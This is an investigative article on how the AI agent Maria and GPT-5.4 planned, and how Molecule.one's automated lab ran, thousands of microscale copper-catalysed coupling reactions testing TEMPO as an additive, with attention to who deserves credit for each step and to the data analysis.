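Molecule.one has not disclosed which language model Maria itself runs on, and its description of the agent as a set of chemistry models is too general to show which one. XYZ reports that Maria "used" GPT-5.4 for its first scientific discovery. For a later project, Molecule.one connected Maria to Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The language model may therefore be replaceable, with Maria supplying the chemistry models, the data and the connection to the laboratory.

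Whether Maria used GPT-5.4 to write the laboratory instructions affects how to divide the credit. If it did, GPT-5.4 both wrote the proposal and, as part of Maria, translated it into instructions. If Maria used another model or ordinary code, GPT-5.4's part in the design ended with the proposal. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle which happened. OpenAI credits "the system" with designing the experiments in one place, "the model" in another, and Maria with generating the grids in a third.

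The companies have also not published the instructions Maria received, the first version of its grid, or any record of how it chose the substrates.

### From a plan to the contents of a well

The Supporting Information shows the plan after it was turned into experiments. Each row of a table lists one set of conditions, with a temperature, the amounts of the two partners, a base, a copper salt, an oxidant, a solvent mixture and a total volume. A separate procedure lists the stock solutions, which are concentrated solutions prepared in advance so that a robot only has to measure out liquid.

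Rzymkowski and colleagues give the most complete recipe for the TEMPO condition that eventually performed best, in the second campaign. Each well received:

- 2 microlitres of sulfonamide at 200 millimolar in dimethylacetamide (DMA), or 0.4 micromoles
- 2.58 microlitres of boronic acid at the same concentration, or 1.29 molecules for every molecule of sulfonamide
- 2 microlitres of extra DMA and 16 microlitres of diglyme, a solvent with a high boiling point
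- 2 microlitres of copper acetate at 40 millimolar in DMA, which makes 20 mol% copper
- 4 microlitres of TEMPO at 200 millimolar in diglyme, or two molecules per sulfonamide
- potassium carbonate as a coating on small beads, again two units per sulfonamide

The liquids total 28.58 microlitres, with 8.58 of DMA and 20 of diglyme, so the solvent ratio is 3 to 7. The extra 0.58 microlitres is there because the reaction uses more boronic acid than the other partner. In the one condition set that uses equal amounts, the robot adds 2 microlitres of boronic acid and the total is exactly 28.

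These calculations are simple but easy to get wrong because the quantities depend on one another. A stock solution that is too weak takes up too much of the well, and one that is too strong may not stay dissolved. Each stock also adds its own solvent to the well. The authors wanted diglyme as the main solvent, for instance, but could not avoid DMA because the substrates came dissolved in it.

GPT-5.4 had already done similar calculations for its own plan, so a purely mechanical translation could have kept most of the plan's volumes and added the names of 60 molecules.

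### The plan and the first campaign side by side

The table compares the last plan in OpenAI's reasoning trace with the conditions Rzymkowski and colleagues list for the first campaign. "Nobody" in the last column means no source names Maria, GPT-5.4 or a person as responsible. The preprint often uses "we", as chemistry papers do, which doesn't show whether the chemists made a decision themselves or accepted it.

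| | GPT-5.4's last published plan | First campaign | Whom the sources credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substrates | 50 boronic acids × 10 sulfonamides (500 pairs) | 8 boronic acids × 12 sulfonamides (96 pairs) | Nobody |
| Condition sets | 10 | 53 | Nobody |
| Reactions | 5,000 | 5,088 | Nobody |
| Volume | 50 microlitres | 28.58 microlitres | Nobody |
| Sulfonamide | 1.0 micromole at 20 millimolar | 0.4 micromoles at 14 millimolar | Nobody |
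| Boronic acid per sulfonamide | 1.5 | 1.29 | Nobody |
| Solvent | DMSO and water | DMA, usually with dioxane or diglyme; some water in 18 sets | Chemists, for removing DMSO; nobody for the replacements |
| Copper | 1 mol% in seven sets, 2 mol% in one, 20 mol% in two | 10 mol% in 33 sets, 20 mol% in six, 40 mol% in 14 | Nobody |
| Base | Cesium fluoride in nine sets, lutidine in one | Cesium fluoride in 20, potassium carbonate in 17, lutidine in 16 | Nobody |
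| Oxidants | Six | Ten, including hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, which GPT-5.4 had dropped | Nobody |
| TEMPO per sulfonamide | 0.2 (from an earlier version; the last plan gives no new dose) | 1 | Nobody |
| Temperature and time | 55 °C, 18 hours | 60 °C (80 °C in one set), 18 hours | Nobody |
| After the reaction | EDTA to bind copper, plus sulfite or thiosulfate to destroy leftover oxidant | EDTA, with no sulfite or thiosulfate in the procedure | Nobody |

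Some of the plan stayed the same. The stock solutions of both reaction partners were still 200 millimolar, though in a different solvent. Five of the six oxidants stayed, copper acetate remained the catalyst, and air remained the baseline. The experiments still tested one family of reactions on a broad set of molecules, with and without various oxidants.

### Why the chemists removed DMSO

DMSO dissolves both salts and drug-like molecules, so laboratories often use it for stock solutions. But a strong oxidant can add an oxygen to its sulfur atom, which turns the DMSO into dimethyl sulfone and uses up the oxidant. OpenAI says the chemists avoided DMSO because they "were concerned it could react with the stronger oxidants used as comparisons".

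This worry was reasonable because the planned reactions had far more DMSO than oxidant. A 50-microlitre reaction that is about 62% DMSO contains roughly 436 micromoles of it, and GPT-5.4 had planned to add 1 micromole of most oxidants. With more than 400 molecules of DMSO for each molecule of oxidant, even a slow reaction between the two could have left little oxidant for the copper.

Without the correction, if persulfate had failed to improve the yield, the chemists could not have told whether persulfate was unsuitable or the DMSO had consumed it. The DMSO would have affected TEMPO less, because TEMPO is a mild oxidant, so the comparison behind the project's main claim would have favoured TEMPO for a reason unrelated to the coupling.

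The solvent change affected every well. The substrates needed new stock solutions, and Rzymkowski and colleagues had to add water for several of the stronger oxidants, which are salts and would not dissolve in the new organic solvents. The change may also explain why hydrogen peroxide came back, since GPT-5.4 had excluded it partly because it could oxidise DMSO. It would not explain the return of Oxone, which GPT-5.4 had excluded mainly because it added a lot of salt and little new information.

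### Fewer molecules, more conditions

The grid probably changed for a practical reason. A 96-well plate has 8 rows and 12 columns, so 8 boronic acids and 12 sulfonamides fill it exactly, with one pair in each well and one condition set on each plate. GPT-5.4's 500 pairs don't divide evenly into plates. Its 5,000 reactions would have needed 53 plates, with only eight wells used on the last, and the first campaign had 53 condition sets. The overall scale therefore seems to have stayed the same while the layout changed to suit the equipment.

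The number of boronic acids fell from 50 to 8, so the campaign could provide much less information about which of them benefit. But GPT-5.4 would have tested TEMPO on 500 pairs with a single combination of copper, base and solvent, whereas the laboratory ran 576 reactions with TEMPO using six combinations. The laboratory's design was therefore more likely to detect a benefit from TEMPO that occurred only with a certain base or solvent.

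That may have mattered, because the best condition in the first campaign used potassium carbonate and diglyme. GPT-5.4's last plan left out potassium carbonate and included diglyme only as a possible extra solvent in the second round. The team took its baseline from the study by Doyle's laboratory, where potassium carbonate had worked well.

### More copper and a different question

The copper change matters most for the science. GPT-5.4's hypothesis was about reactions with very little copper, 1 mol%, and the project never tested it at that level. Every reaction in the first campaign used at least 10 mol%, and the second campaign went no lower than 2.5 mol%.

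Instead, the first campaign tested whether an oxidant could improve the coupling at ordinary copper levels. That question is more useful to a medicinal chemist, who needs a product and can tolerate some extra copper, than to a manufacturer, who has to remove the copper from the product. The project's original goal was large-scale manufacturing.

No source gives a reason for the increase. Reactions with very little copper might have produced too little to measure. GPT-5.4 had raised this concern in phase 2 and used 2 mol% in one of its plans because of it. This explanation is more likely than a limit on the robots, which could probably have handled less copper, since they dispensed much weaker copper solutions in the second campaign. The Doyle group's practical conditions, at 20 mol%, also gave the team an obvious starting point.

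### Which oxidants, and how much of each

The laboratory brought back hydrogen peroxide and Oxone, and added Dess–Martin periodinane and sodium percarbonate, a solid that releases hydrogen peroxide. Dess–Martin periodinane is a hypervalent iodine compound, a class that GPT-5.4 had left out in phase 2 because the results would be hard to interpret. The campaign's list also has "tert-butyl peroxide" where GPT-5.4 had specified tert-butyl hydroperoxide. "Tert-butyl peroxide" normally refers to di-tert-butyl peroxide, a different compound that is common in Chan–Lam research.

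GPT-5.4 had specified a smaller dose of TEMPO than of the other oxidants, but the laboratory used a full equivalent of TEMPO and half an equivalent of most of the strong oxidants. Rzymkowski and colleagues explain that the mild organic oxidants posed little risk to the substrates, while too much of a strong one might damage them. This is sensible, but at a full equivalent TEMPO could be an ordinary reagent that the reaction uses up, rather than a mediator that air regenerates.

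The preprint lists Selectfluor among the oxidants used at 0.5 equivalents, but every Selectfluor entry in the condition table has 1 equivalent, so the actual grid didn't quite match the stated rule. The discrepancy doesn't affect TEMPO.

A more important loss was the careful solvent matching that had taken up much of phase 3. In the first campaign, all 18 condition sets with Selectfluor, persulfate, percarbonate or Oxone contained added water, but none of the six sets without an oxidant did. The water may have contributed when these oxidants performed badly.

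TEMPO had better controls. Three of its six condition sets have an exact counterpart without an oxidant, including the set that performed best. This made the grid a fair test of whether TEMPO helps, though it was a weaker test of why the strong oxidants don't help.

### Were the corrections slight?

OpenAI says Maria generated the experimental grids "with slight corrections by humans", and elsewhere calls the corrections "limited". Taken literally, these statements describe the difference between Maria's grid and the final one. The table instead compares GPT-5.4's last published plan with the final grid, and the difference between those is large.

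OpenAI also says that removing DMSO was the largest human correction. If so, either people didn't raise the copper tenfold, or they considered that a smaller change than replacing a solvent. The second explanation is hard to accept, because the extra copper changed the hypothesis the experiment could test.

Maria may have made most of the changes. If so, it would have chosen the molecules, added potassium carbonate, expanded the list of oxidants and increased the dose of TEMPO fivefold. That would make it responsible for a good part of the experimental design as well as for translating the plan. Maria quite plausibly set the layout and volumes, since fitting reactions into plates is the kind of work Molecule.one built it to do.

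GPT-5.4 might also have made some of them itself. The chemists approved a final proposal that OpenAI hasn't published. That proposal may have been closer to the campaign than the last plan in the trace was. In that case both "translated" and "slight" could be accurate, but the trace would be a poor guide to what GPT-5.4 finally proposed.

The chemists may have done more than OpenAI's wording suggests. Rzymkowski and colleagues write that "we designed" the campaign, and they give chemical reasons for the doses, the added water and the choice of baseline conditions. This is only modest evidence, because they could also explain choices that software made. But OpenAI says the chemists reviewed the experimental plans, so they at least had the chance to change these choices and accepted the ones they left alone.

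A mixture of all three seems most likely. The chemists' changes to Maria's draft may have been "slight", but the experiment had moved more than slightly from GPT-5.4's published plan.

Molecule.one has been clearer about this step in its later project with Google. According to *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, an article on a Ukrainian news site, Gemini and Maria together took 30 minutes to produce a detailed plan for 384 experiments, which then went to chemists to check and correct. For OAI-M1-03, neither company has said how long Maria took to produce the grid or how long the chemists spent correcting it.

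## What the automated lab ran, and what it needed from people

Once the grid was complete, the work moved to Maria Lab. The two campaigns filled 105 plates, 53 in the first and 52 in the second, with a reaction in all 96 wells of each plate. Machines measured out the ingredients, heated the mixtures and analysed the results. People also worked in the laboratory, but the published procedure rarely shows which steps they did.

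### One well from start to finish

Rzymkowski and colleagues give enough detail to follow a single reaction well under the conditions that worked best. Each sulfonamide and boronic acid starts as a powder from a commercial supplier and is dissolved in the solvent DMA to make a stock solution. The laboratory keeps each solution in a small glass vial, at −20 °C and under inert gas between uses.

The base, potassium carbonate, hardly dissolves in these solvents, so a pipette can't dispense it. Each well needs only 0.11 milligrams, which is too little to weigh out reliably thousands of times. The laboratory therefore uses ChemBeads, tiny beads with a thin coating of the powder. If the coating makes up 5% of the weight, for example, a well needs about 2 milligrams of beads, which a machine can dispense. Potassium carbonate also absorbs moisture from the air, so the laboratory doses the beads in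 a glovebox, a sealed cabinet filled with argon.

An Opentrons OT-2, a benchtop robot that moves pipettes over a deck of plates and containers, adds the liquids. Its multichannel pipettes fill eight wells at once, which suits a grid of 8 boronic acids and 12 sulfonamides. Each of the eight tips can carry a different boronic acid and dispense it in all 12 columns.

The six additions bring the liquid to 28.58 microlitres. With 2-bromobenzenesulfonamide and phenylboronic acid as the partners, the well contains about 0.4 milligrams of solids: 94 micrograms of the sulfonamide, 63 of the boronic acid, 16 of copper acetate, 125 of TEMPO and 111 of potassium carbonate.

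The written procedure seems to skip a step. The stock vials have caps 13 millimetres wide, but the tips of a multichannel pipette are 9 millimetres apart, so eight tips can't dip into eight vials at once. Either the solutions first went into a plate or trough, or the robot used one tip at a time.

The plate then leaves the glovebox and receives a foil seal in ordinary air, which supplies the oxygen for reactions without an added oxidant. There should be enough oxygen, because each well has room for the 190 microlitres of liquid added later, and that volume of air contains about four molecules of oxygen for every molecule of sulfonamide. Leftover argon probably didn't make TEMPO look better than it is by depriving the control reactions of oxygen. Gas in such a shallow well mixes with the surrounding air within a minute or so, and TEMPO also helped when chemists later used vials open to the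 air.

A heated shaker keeps the plate at 60 °C for 18 hours. This is convenient for people because a plate that goes on at 4 p.m. comes off at 10 a.m. the next day.

Each well then gets 190 microlitres of caffeine solution and some EDTA, a compound that binds the copper and stops it from catalysing anything further. The caffeine takes no part in the reaction. Because every well gets the same amount, its signal serves as a reference for estimating how much product is present. After another 90 minutes of stirring, the mixture is spun through a fine filter to remove the beads and other solids.

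Finally, an LC-MS instrument takes half a microlitre of the diluted mixture, less than 0.25% of it. The liquid chromatography (LC) part pushes the sample through a narrow column while the solvent changes from mostly water to mostly acetonitrile, so different compounds come out at different times. A detector records how much light each compound absorbs, and a mass spectrometer (MS) helps identify it by its mass. After three minutes the instrument is ready for the next well.

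In such a short run, two compounds may come out together. The team therefore remeasured the best TEMPO reactions and their oxidant-free controls with a slower, 5.7-minute method and reached the same conclusions. This check covers the project's main comparison but not the other condition sets.

### How long 10,080 reactions take

At three minutes per injection, 10,080 reactions need 30,240 minutes. One instrument working day and night would take 21 days.

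Molecule.one says its laboratory can run 12,000 reactions a week. Measuring them at three minutes each would take 600 hours, so the laboratory would need at least four LCMS instruments. Rzymkowski and colleagues name the model, a Shimadzu LCMS-2020, but do not say how many the laboratory has. Four could have measured the reactions from both campaigns in a little over five days.

The lab also has to heat plates in parallel. On a single-plate shaker, 105 runs of 18 hours would have taken 79 days, most of the three months between the first prompt and the final results. At the advertised pace, about 13 plates would be on shakers at any moment.

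OpenAI gives dates only for the first prompt and for sharing the results, so it is unknown how quickly the laboratory ran the two campaigns. The later project with Google's Gemini 4 offers a rough comparison. According to Сизов, in the Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch report, Maria planned 384 experiments on 12 October 2026, the laboratory ran them two days later, and the analysis came six days after that. At the advertised pace, 384 reactions would use less than six hours of the laboratory's capacity, so most of the eight days went on something other than the robots' work. The chemists' corrections to the plan took some of that time, but the article doesn't explain the rest.

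### A laboratory of cheap robots

Molecule.one presents the laboratory as a bet on running many reactions. To keep them cheap, the company chose volumes of 10 to 100 microlitres and off-the-shelf robots, some of which its staff modified. It estimates that these choices allow about ten times as many reactions for the same budget as comparable efforts. On its partnerships page, the company claims a hundredfold advantage over a conventional laboratory. The two figures may use different baselines, and the company hasn't published costs for either.

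The lab's capacity has grown. *About Molecule One*, an undated company profile on an industry website, gives a rate of more than 5,000 reactions a week. By October 2025, the lab had run 12,000 reactions a week for a month.

That was well above its average. The company counted just over 200,000 reactions in the preceding 12 months, or about 3,900 a week. Its running total then rose from more than 300,000 in October 2025 to more than 400,000 by the time Byrski spoke to XYZ in 2026, after the OpenAI project, so the average probably stayed far below 12,000. Even so, Byrski said that capacity was starting to hold the company back, and that it planned to expand the Polish site and open a similar laboratory in the United States. Demand may come in bursts, or preparation, rather than the robots, may limit how much the laboratory can do.

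Aleksander Szkółka, a Molecule.one chemist and one of the preprint's eight joint first authors, said in 2025 that the team regularly set up more reactions in a day than Szkółka had in five years. At 12,000 reactions a week, the lab runs 2,400 per working day. If Szkółka meant a day at that rate, the earlier pace was at most about two reactions per working day. On that basis, OpenAI's comparison with a chemist who runs three a day seems reasonable, and may slightly overstate a chemist's output.

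### What people did, and what nobody has described

OpenAI says people "assisted with basic laboratory operations" and helped prepare consumables and reagents. It doesn't say how many people were involved or how long they spent. The Supporting Information names the machines but usually doesn't say who operated them. The table combines the two accounts.

| Step | Who or what the sources name | What they leave open |
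|---|---|---|
| Preparing solutions, plates and other supplies | People, who "helped" | How much of this machines did |
| Coating the beads with base | Nobody | Whether the laboratory made or bought them |
| Dosing the base | A solid dispenser | Who refilled it |
| Dosing the liquids | The OT-2 | Who loaded and started it |
| Sealing the plates | Nobody | Whether a person or a machine applied the foil |
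| Heating and shaking | A heated shaker | Who put the plates on and took them off |
| Adding caffeine and EDTA | Nobody | Whether the OT-2 did this too |
| Filtering | A filter plate | Who transferred the mixtures and loaded the centrifuge |
| Measuring | The LC-MS instrument | Who loaded it |
| Moving plates between machines | Nobody | Whether people or a robot arm carried them |

The OT-2 probably added the caffeine. It had a second, larger pipette, which the optimised recipe needs only for the final 190-microlitre addition.

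Moving the plates is the biggest gap. A standard OT-2 has no arm for carrying plates to other machines. Molecule.one modifies its equipment and could have built one, but no such arm appears in the project's documents. Each plate had to be moved four times, from the glovebox to the sealing step, then to a shaker, a centrifuge and an LC-MS instrument, for a total of 420 moves. Someone carrying several plates at a time could have done this in a few hours spread over the campaigns, but the experiments would have stopped without it.

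It is also unclear how Maria AI's instructions reached the robot. The OT-2 runs programs written in the Python programming language, so software could control it without a person retyping anything. Neither company has published one of these programs or said whether a person had to approve and start each run.

The published evidence shows that Maria Lab automates dosing, heating and measurement, while people prepare the materials and perhaps do most of the work between machines. Molecule.one calls it a "dark" laboratory, a term for factories that can run with the lights off because nobody works in them. The evidence doesn't support that literally, though the laboratory may well be dark for long stretches, such as overnight, while the shakers and LC-MS instruments run. In the preprint, Rzymkowski and colleagues use a narrower phrase, "automated liquid-handling workflows", which fits the procedure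 better.

Byrski told XYZ that AI is the laboratory's main operator and that people play a supporting role, which is compatible with OpenAI's account. In the same interview he said that the project had worked "without a critical role for humans". That claim is harder to defend, even for the physical work, because robots can't run reactions until someone has ordered and loaded the reagents.

In 2025 Molecule.one argued that the bottleneck in automating laboratories was the decision-making "brain", not the robot. Byrski later told TechCrunch that laboratory work is designed around people, and that automating one part exposes steps nobody had noticed or moves the bottleneck to the next part. He said Molecule.one had avoided this by building the laboratory and its AI models together. That may be true, but the project's documents don't show that machines had taken over plate handling or the preparation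 of stock solutions, which are the kind of steps he was describing.

OpenAI says that human chemists "retained control of the physical infrastructure", and treats this as a safeguard in addition to their choice of proposals. It gives no details, but the procedure suggests one form of control, since Maria could only use chemicals that people had bought and put within the robots' reach.

### When three substrates ran out

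Between the campaigns, the laboratory ran out of one boronic acid and two sulfonamides and replaced them. No source identifies who noticed the shortages or who chose the replacements.

In the first campaign, each sulfonamide went into 424 wells, which together used 0.17 millimoles, or about 40 milligrams of a compound such as 2-bromobenzenesulfonamide. A single reaction in one of the chemists' vials later used more, 0.225 millimoles. The laboratory must have started with little of the missing compounds, lost some in vials and pipette tips, or used some elsewhere.

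Replacing one boronic acid and two sulfonamides changed 26 of the grid's 96 pairs in the second campaign. The new boronic acid was in 12 pairs and the new sulfonamides were in 16, with two pairs in common. Averages from the two campaigns are therefore not directly comparable. The project's main comparison, with and without TEMPO, avoids this problem because both averages come from the second campaign.

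### What small volumes allow, and how they can mislead

Small volumes made an experiment of this size practical. All 10,080 reactions used a total of 0.29 litres of liquid and about 4 millimoles of sulfonamide, which is a little under a gram if the average molecule weighs as much as 2-bromobenzenesulfonamide. At the scale of the chemists' vials, the same experiment would have required 54 litres of solvent and more than half a kilogram of sulfonamides, and someone would have had to dispose of the waste.

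OpenAI warns that very small experiments can introduce artefacts (effects of the method itself). It doesn't list any, but the procedure could produce several. An error of 0.2 microlitres would be trivial in a vial but is a tenth of the sulfonamide in a well. The caffeine can correct for differences in injection volume, but not for a pipette delivering too little sulfonamide at the start. Losing 3 microlitres of solvent would make the mixture more than 10% more concentrated. Dioxane evaporates more readily than diglyme, so the first campaign's solvent comparisons may partly reflect how well the foil sealed the plates.

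A shallow layer of liquid also takes up oxygen more easily than a deep one, which could help the reactions that rely on air. The base sits on beads in a few hundredths of a millilitre of liquid, and gentle shaking may not mix it as thoroughly as a magnetic stirrer would.

With this format, Rzymkowski and colleagues also had to work at 14 millimolar, a third of the concentration in the chemists' vials, because the substrates would not all dissolve at higher concentrations. Dilution slows the reaction between the two partners, but not the kinds of decomposition that a boronic acid undergoes by itself. Yields on the plates may therefore have been lower than a chemist would get in practice.

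Random errors of this kind matter less across 96 pairs, because wells with too much of something tend to offset wells with too little. A fault that affects a whole plate is more serious, because each condition set seems to have had its own plate, so a loose seal or a cool spot on a shaker would look like the effect of an additive. TEMPO was on 48 of the 105 plates, alone or with another oxidant, and yields generally rose with its dose, so one or two bad plates could not have produced the overall result. But one bad plate could explain the result for an additive that appeared on only one, such as the cheaper 4-hydroxy-TEMPO.

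There were few repeats to show how much results varied between plates. Four condition sets from the first campaign ran again in the second, including the best one with TEMPO and two without an oxidant. The second campaign's list also includes one set twice, with TEMPO and four equivalents of cesium fluoride. This may be a misprint, since potassium phosphate appears once at two equivalents and once at four. Rzymkowski and colleagues don't discuss how closely the repeats agreed.

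## Who analysed the data and designed the second round

The first campaign left Molecule.one with 5,088 chromatograms, which are graphs of what came out of the LC-MS column and when. OpenAI says Maria AI analysed the raw data and "returned structured results to GPT‑5.4", apparently the amount of product in each well. Byrski told Buntz that GPT-5.4 "then reanalyzed the data and proposed a 2nd cycle".

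The evidence for Maria's part is much better than the evidence for GPT-5.4's. The Supporting Information describes some of the calculation, and the preprint reports the results. The only evidence for GPT-5.4's part is the companies' own statements. Neither company has published the structured results, GPT-5.4's reanalysis or its proposal for the second campaign, and the reasoning trace stops before the first reaction. OpenAI also describes the model's role in different ways, saying in one place that it "helped design and analyze experiments" and in another that it "designed follow-up experiments".

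Byrski said the second cycle used the same workflow as the first, so chemists presumably wrote prompts and approved the experiments again. GPT-5.4 also depended on Maria's output. If it received a table of yields and not the chromatograms, it could not have detected that Maria had measured the wrong peak.

### From a peak to a yield

Chemists usually measure a yield by isolating and weighing the product, or by comparing its signal with that of a pure sample. Neither was practical here because the two campaigns could form 122 different coupling products, and someone would have had to make and purify each one to calibrate the detector.

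In place of the pure sample, Molecule.one used a prediction of how strongly each product should absorb light. It needed this because the size of a compound's peak depends on both how much of the compound is present and how strongly it absorbs. The team made the predictions with density functional theory, a standard way of calculating how electrons behave in a molecule. Every well also contained a known amount of caffeine, which the team used as a reference for working out the amount of product.

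In its simplest form, a calculation of this kind looks like this:

estimated yield = 0.25 × (product peak area ÷ caffeine peak area) × (caffeine absorption ÷ product absorption)

The 0.25 comes from the recipe, in which each well receives one molecule of caffeine for every four of sulfonamide. If the product and caffeine absorb equally strongly, peaks of equal area mean a 25% yield. If the product absorbs twice as strongly, the same peaks mean 12.5%. The project's actual formula is confidential and may include other corrections.

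Rzymkowski and colleagues measured the area of the caffeine peak at a single wavelength, 254 nanometres, and the area of the product's peak by adding up its signal over the detector's whole range, 210 to 500 nanometres. Some areas came directly from the instrument's software. Molecule.one calculated others, counting only the part of the peak between the points where it falls to half its height above the surrounding signal.

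For an ideal bell-shaped peak, that part holds about 76% of the area. If the instrument's software measures whole peaks, the two methods differ by roughly a quarter, and the confidential step would have to correct for the difference. Without a correction, the errors might not be random. Software tends to miss small peaks, so the in-house method may have handled more of the low yields and made them look even lower.

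None of this arithmetic needs a language model, because once someone has written the code, it runs the same way all 10,080 times. OpenAI credits the analysis to Maria but hasn't said which parts used AI models and which were ordinary signal processing.

### Which errors matter

An error in a product's predicted absorption changes the measured yield of every reaction that makes that product by the same factor. If the prediction is 20% too high, true yields of 24% without TEMPO and 36% with it are measured as 20% and 30%. The yield with TEMPO is still 1.5 times the yield without it, so comparisons within a pair remain accurate. But the better reaction no longer counts as a hit, because its measured yield isn't above 30%. Hit rates are therefore more sensitive to the confidential calculation than relative gains are.

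In the last plan in OpenAI's trace, GPT-5.4 had proposed comparing signals within each substrate pair because these comparisons mattered more than "an uncertain absolute microscale yield". However, the preprint's main numbers are absolute yields and a count based on them.

TEMPO absorbs ultraviolet light, so if it left the column together with a product, it could make that product's peak look bigger. This error would affect only the reactions with TEMPO. The team rechecked the best TEMPO reactions and their controls with slower LC-MS runs, which makes the error unlikely to explain the overall result. Byrski also told Buntz that yields measured at microlitre scale tend to come out lower than yields from larger batches, which would affect reactions with and without TEMPO.

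### What outsiders cannot check

Rzymkowski and colleagues write that their methods for predicting absorption and estimating yield "may be shared confidentially upon request", but neither the methods nor the raw data are public.

Outside chemists cannot check how 5,088 chromatograms became a ranking of ten oxidants, because they have neither the chromatograms nor the methods. With the chromatograms alone, they could apply their own absorption values and see whether TEMPO still ranked first. If they had only the methods, they could at least test the calculation on compounds they had measured themselves.

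Rzymkowski and colleagues report that in the first campaign, 9.9% of reactions without an oxidant passed the threshold, as did 26.6% of those with TEMPO. Each figure should be a share of 96 pairs, but they work out at 9.5 and 25.5 pairs, which aren't whole numbers. The team may have averaged two measurements of each plate or left out some failed wells. Either would be reasonable, and anyone with the raw data could quickly check.

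The withheld methods probably have commercial value, because measuring thousands of products without pure samples is a large part of what Molecule.one sells. A company can have good reasons to protect such methods, but readers must then take the analysis of the robots' experiments largely on trust. The chemists' later work by hand provides a separate check, but only on a small number of pairs.

### The first campaign's results

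At 10 mol% copper, reactions without an added oxidant had a mean estimated yield of 12.2%. With one equivalent of TEMPO, the mean was 19.6%, and the hit rate rose from 9.9% to 26.6%. Rzymkowski and colleagues report that NMO and tert-butyl peroxide gave about the same mean yield as no oxidant, or slightly more. The other seven oxidants substantially reduced the mean yield.

Strong oxidants also often increased oxidative deboronation, a side reaction that destroys the boronic acid, while TEMPO reduced it. Rzymkowski and colleagues conclude that TEMPO does more than supply extra oxidising power, since stronger oxidants supply more and gave worse results. Many of the strong-oxidant reactions contained added water, which weakens this argument a little. However, hydrogen peroxide, benzoquinone and Dess–Martin periodinane also lowered the yield in the same organic solvents used with TEMPO.

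The comparison is less direct than it looks because the reactions with and without TEMPO used different recipes. The TEMPO reactions contained potassium carbonate, with diglyme as the main solvent, while those without an oxidant contained cesium fluoride and dioxane. The team had picked the best-performing recipe at 10 mol% copper for each oxidant, and for no oxidant, and compared those recipes.

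This comparison is fair to the reactions without an oxidant. The laboratory had also run the TEMPO recipe, with its potassium carbonate and diglyme, without the TEMPO. The team chose the cesium fluoride version instead, so the potassium carbonate version must have performed no better by whatever measure they used. Comparing the TEMPO recipe with the potassium carbonate version would therefore probably have shown an equal or larger gain.

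Picking the best results favours whatever was tried most often. At 10 mol% copper, TEMPO had four recipes, most other oxidants and the oxidant-free condition had three each, and Dess–Martin periodinane had two. One extra attempt is a small advantage that can't plausibly account for a rise from 12.2% to 19.6%.

The team also compared the best recipe for each oxidant, regardless of copper level. The best recipe without an oxidant used 40 mol% copper, and the best one with TEMPO outperformed it using 10 mol%.

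### Who set the threshold at 30%

Rzymkowski and colleagues write that they ranked conditions by hit rate because they "prioritized robustness across the substrate set". They wanted conditions that work acceptably on many molecules rather than very well on a few.

No source identifies who chose the 30% minimum yield. GPT-5.4's published plans set limits on side products but no minimum yield. GPT-5.4 could have introduced the threshold during the reanalysis, it could have been a default in Maria, or a chemist could have picked it. People wrote the manuscript, so they at least accepted it. It is also unknown whether the threshold was set before anyone saw the data.

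TEMPO also had the highest mean yield, so its win did not depend on the choice of threshold. The threshold did affect how large the benefit sounds. In the second campaign, TEMPO raised the mean yield by about half but more than doubled the hit rate. A different threshold would have given a different multiple, and the raw data needed to calculate it are not public.

### What the second campaign tested

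In the condition table that Rzymkowski and colleagues published, most of the 52 condition sets start from the best recipe of the first campaign (one equivalent of TEMPO, 10 mol% copper, potassium carbonate, and a mixture of DMA and diglyme) and change one or two things.

| What varied | Condition sets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Copper and TEMPO | 22 | 2.5 to 40 mol% copper; up to 2 equivalents of TEMPO |
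| Base | 10 | Seven bases, some at two doses |
| Solvent | 6 | Dioxane, DMA alone, n-butanol, mixtures with water |
| Copper source | 3 | Copper triflate, copper chloride, a copper(I) salt |
| Compounds related to TEMPO | 3 | 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, 4-oxo-TEMPO, pentamethylpiperidine |
| Other oxidants | 3 | NMO alone; TEMPO with NMO or benzoquinone |
| Amount of boronic acid | 2 | 1 or 2 molecules per sulfonamide |
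| Potassium tert-butoxide in n-butanol and water | 2 | With and without TEMPO |
| Temperature | 1 | 80 °C |

Twenty of the 22 sets in the top row form a complete grid of four copper amounts (2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mol%) and five TEMPO amounts (0, 0.05, 0.25, 1 and 2 equivalents). The preprint's text gives the lowest TEMPO dose as 0.25 equivalents, but the table includes four sets at 0.05. The grid is the best part of the design because it can show whether more TEMPO gives more product and whether extra copper has the same effect.

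The two sets with potassium tert-butoxide are also valuable because they resemble the recipe that Doyle's laboratory had settled on for larger batches, though they use n-butanol instead of ethanol. They come close to testing whether TEMPO improves on the best earlier method, which the first campaign couldn't do. But the TEMPO dose was only 0.25 equivalents, and Rzymkowski and colleagues don't discuss the result.

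### The sketch GPT-5.4 made before any data

In the last plan in OpenAI's trace, GPT-5.4 had already outlined a second round with 300 substrate pairs and 16 condition sets. Comparing this outline with the real campaign gives some indirect evidence about who designed the campaign.

Several details of the earlier plans recur in the second campaign. The sketch centres on a grid of copper against oxidant. It also includes a test with four equivalents of cesium fluoride, a solvent mixture containing diglyme and water, and half an equivalent of the best mild oxidant. The second campaign had all of these, with TEMPO as the mild oxidant and DMA in place of DMSO. An earlier phase 3 draft included a test of potassium tert-butoxide with and without a mild oxidant. GPT-5.4 dropped this test because it changed the base and the solvent at the same time, but the laboratory ran a version of it anyway. One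 of the phase 2 plans had included both copper triflate and copper chloride.

These similarities fit Byrski's account that GPT-5.4 proposed the second cycle, but they don't prove it, because many of the choices are obvious. A chemist who wanted to optimise a copper reaction would vary the copper, the base and the solvent, and anyone who had read the Doyle group's paper might try potassium tert-butoxide. A chemist could also have worked from GPT-5.4's sketch.

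The second campaign differed from GPT-5.4's outline in several ways. GPT-5.4 had planned to carry the best harsh oxidant forward for comparison and to test propylene carbonate as a solvent, but the campaign did neither. The outline suggested 0.25 to 1 mol% copper, but the campaign started at 2.5 mol%. GPT-5.4 also proposed selecting pairs that had responded in informative ways, including some failures, but the laboratory kept the same 8 by 12 grid, apart from three molecules that had run out.

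The purpose had changed too. GPT-5.4's original aim was to map which pairs respond to oxidants and why, "rather than a universal oxidant ranking". Rzymkowski and colleagues write that the second campaign was meant to optimise the reaction with TEMPO. The sets with related compounds are also new, and they only make sense if TEMPO had already worked. So a person or system redesigned the follow-up around the first results. OpenAI and Byrski say GPT-5.4 did this, and nothing in the condition table contradicts them.

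### More TEMPO, more product

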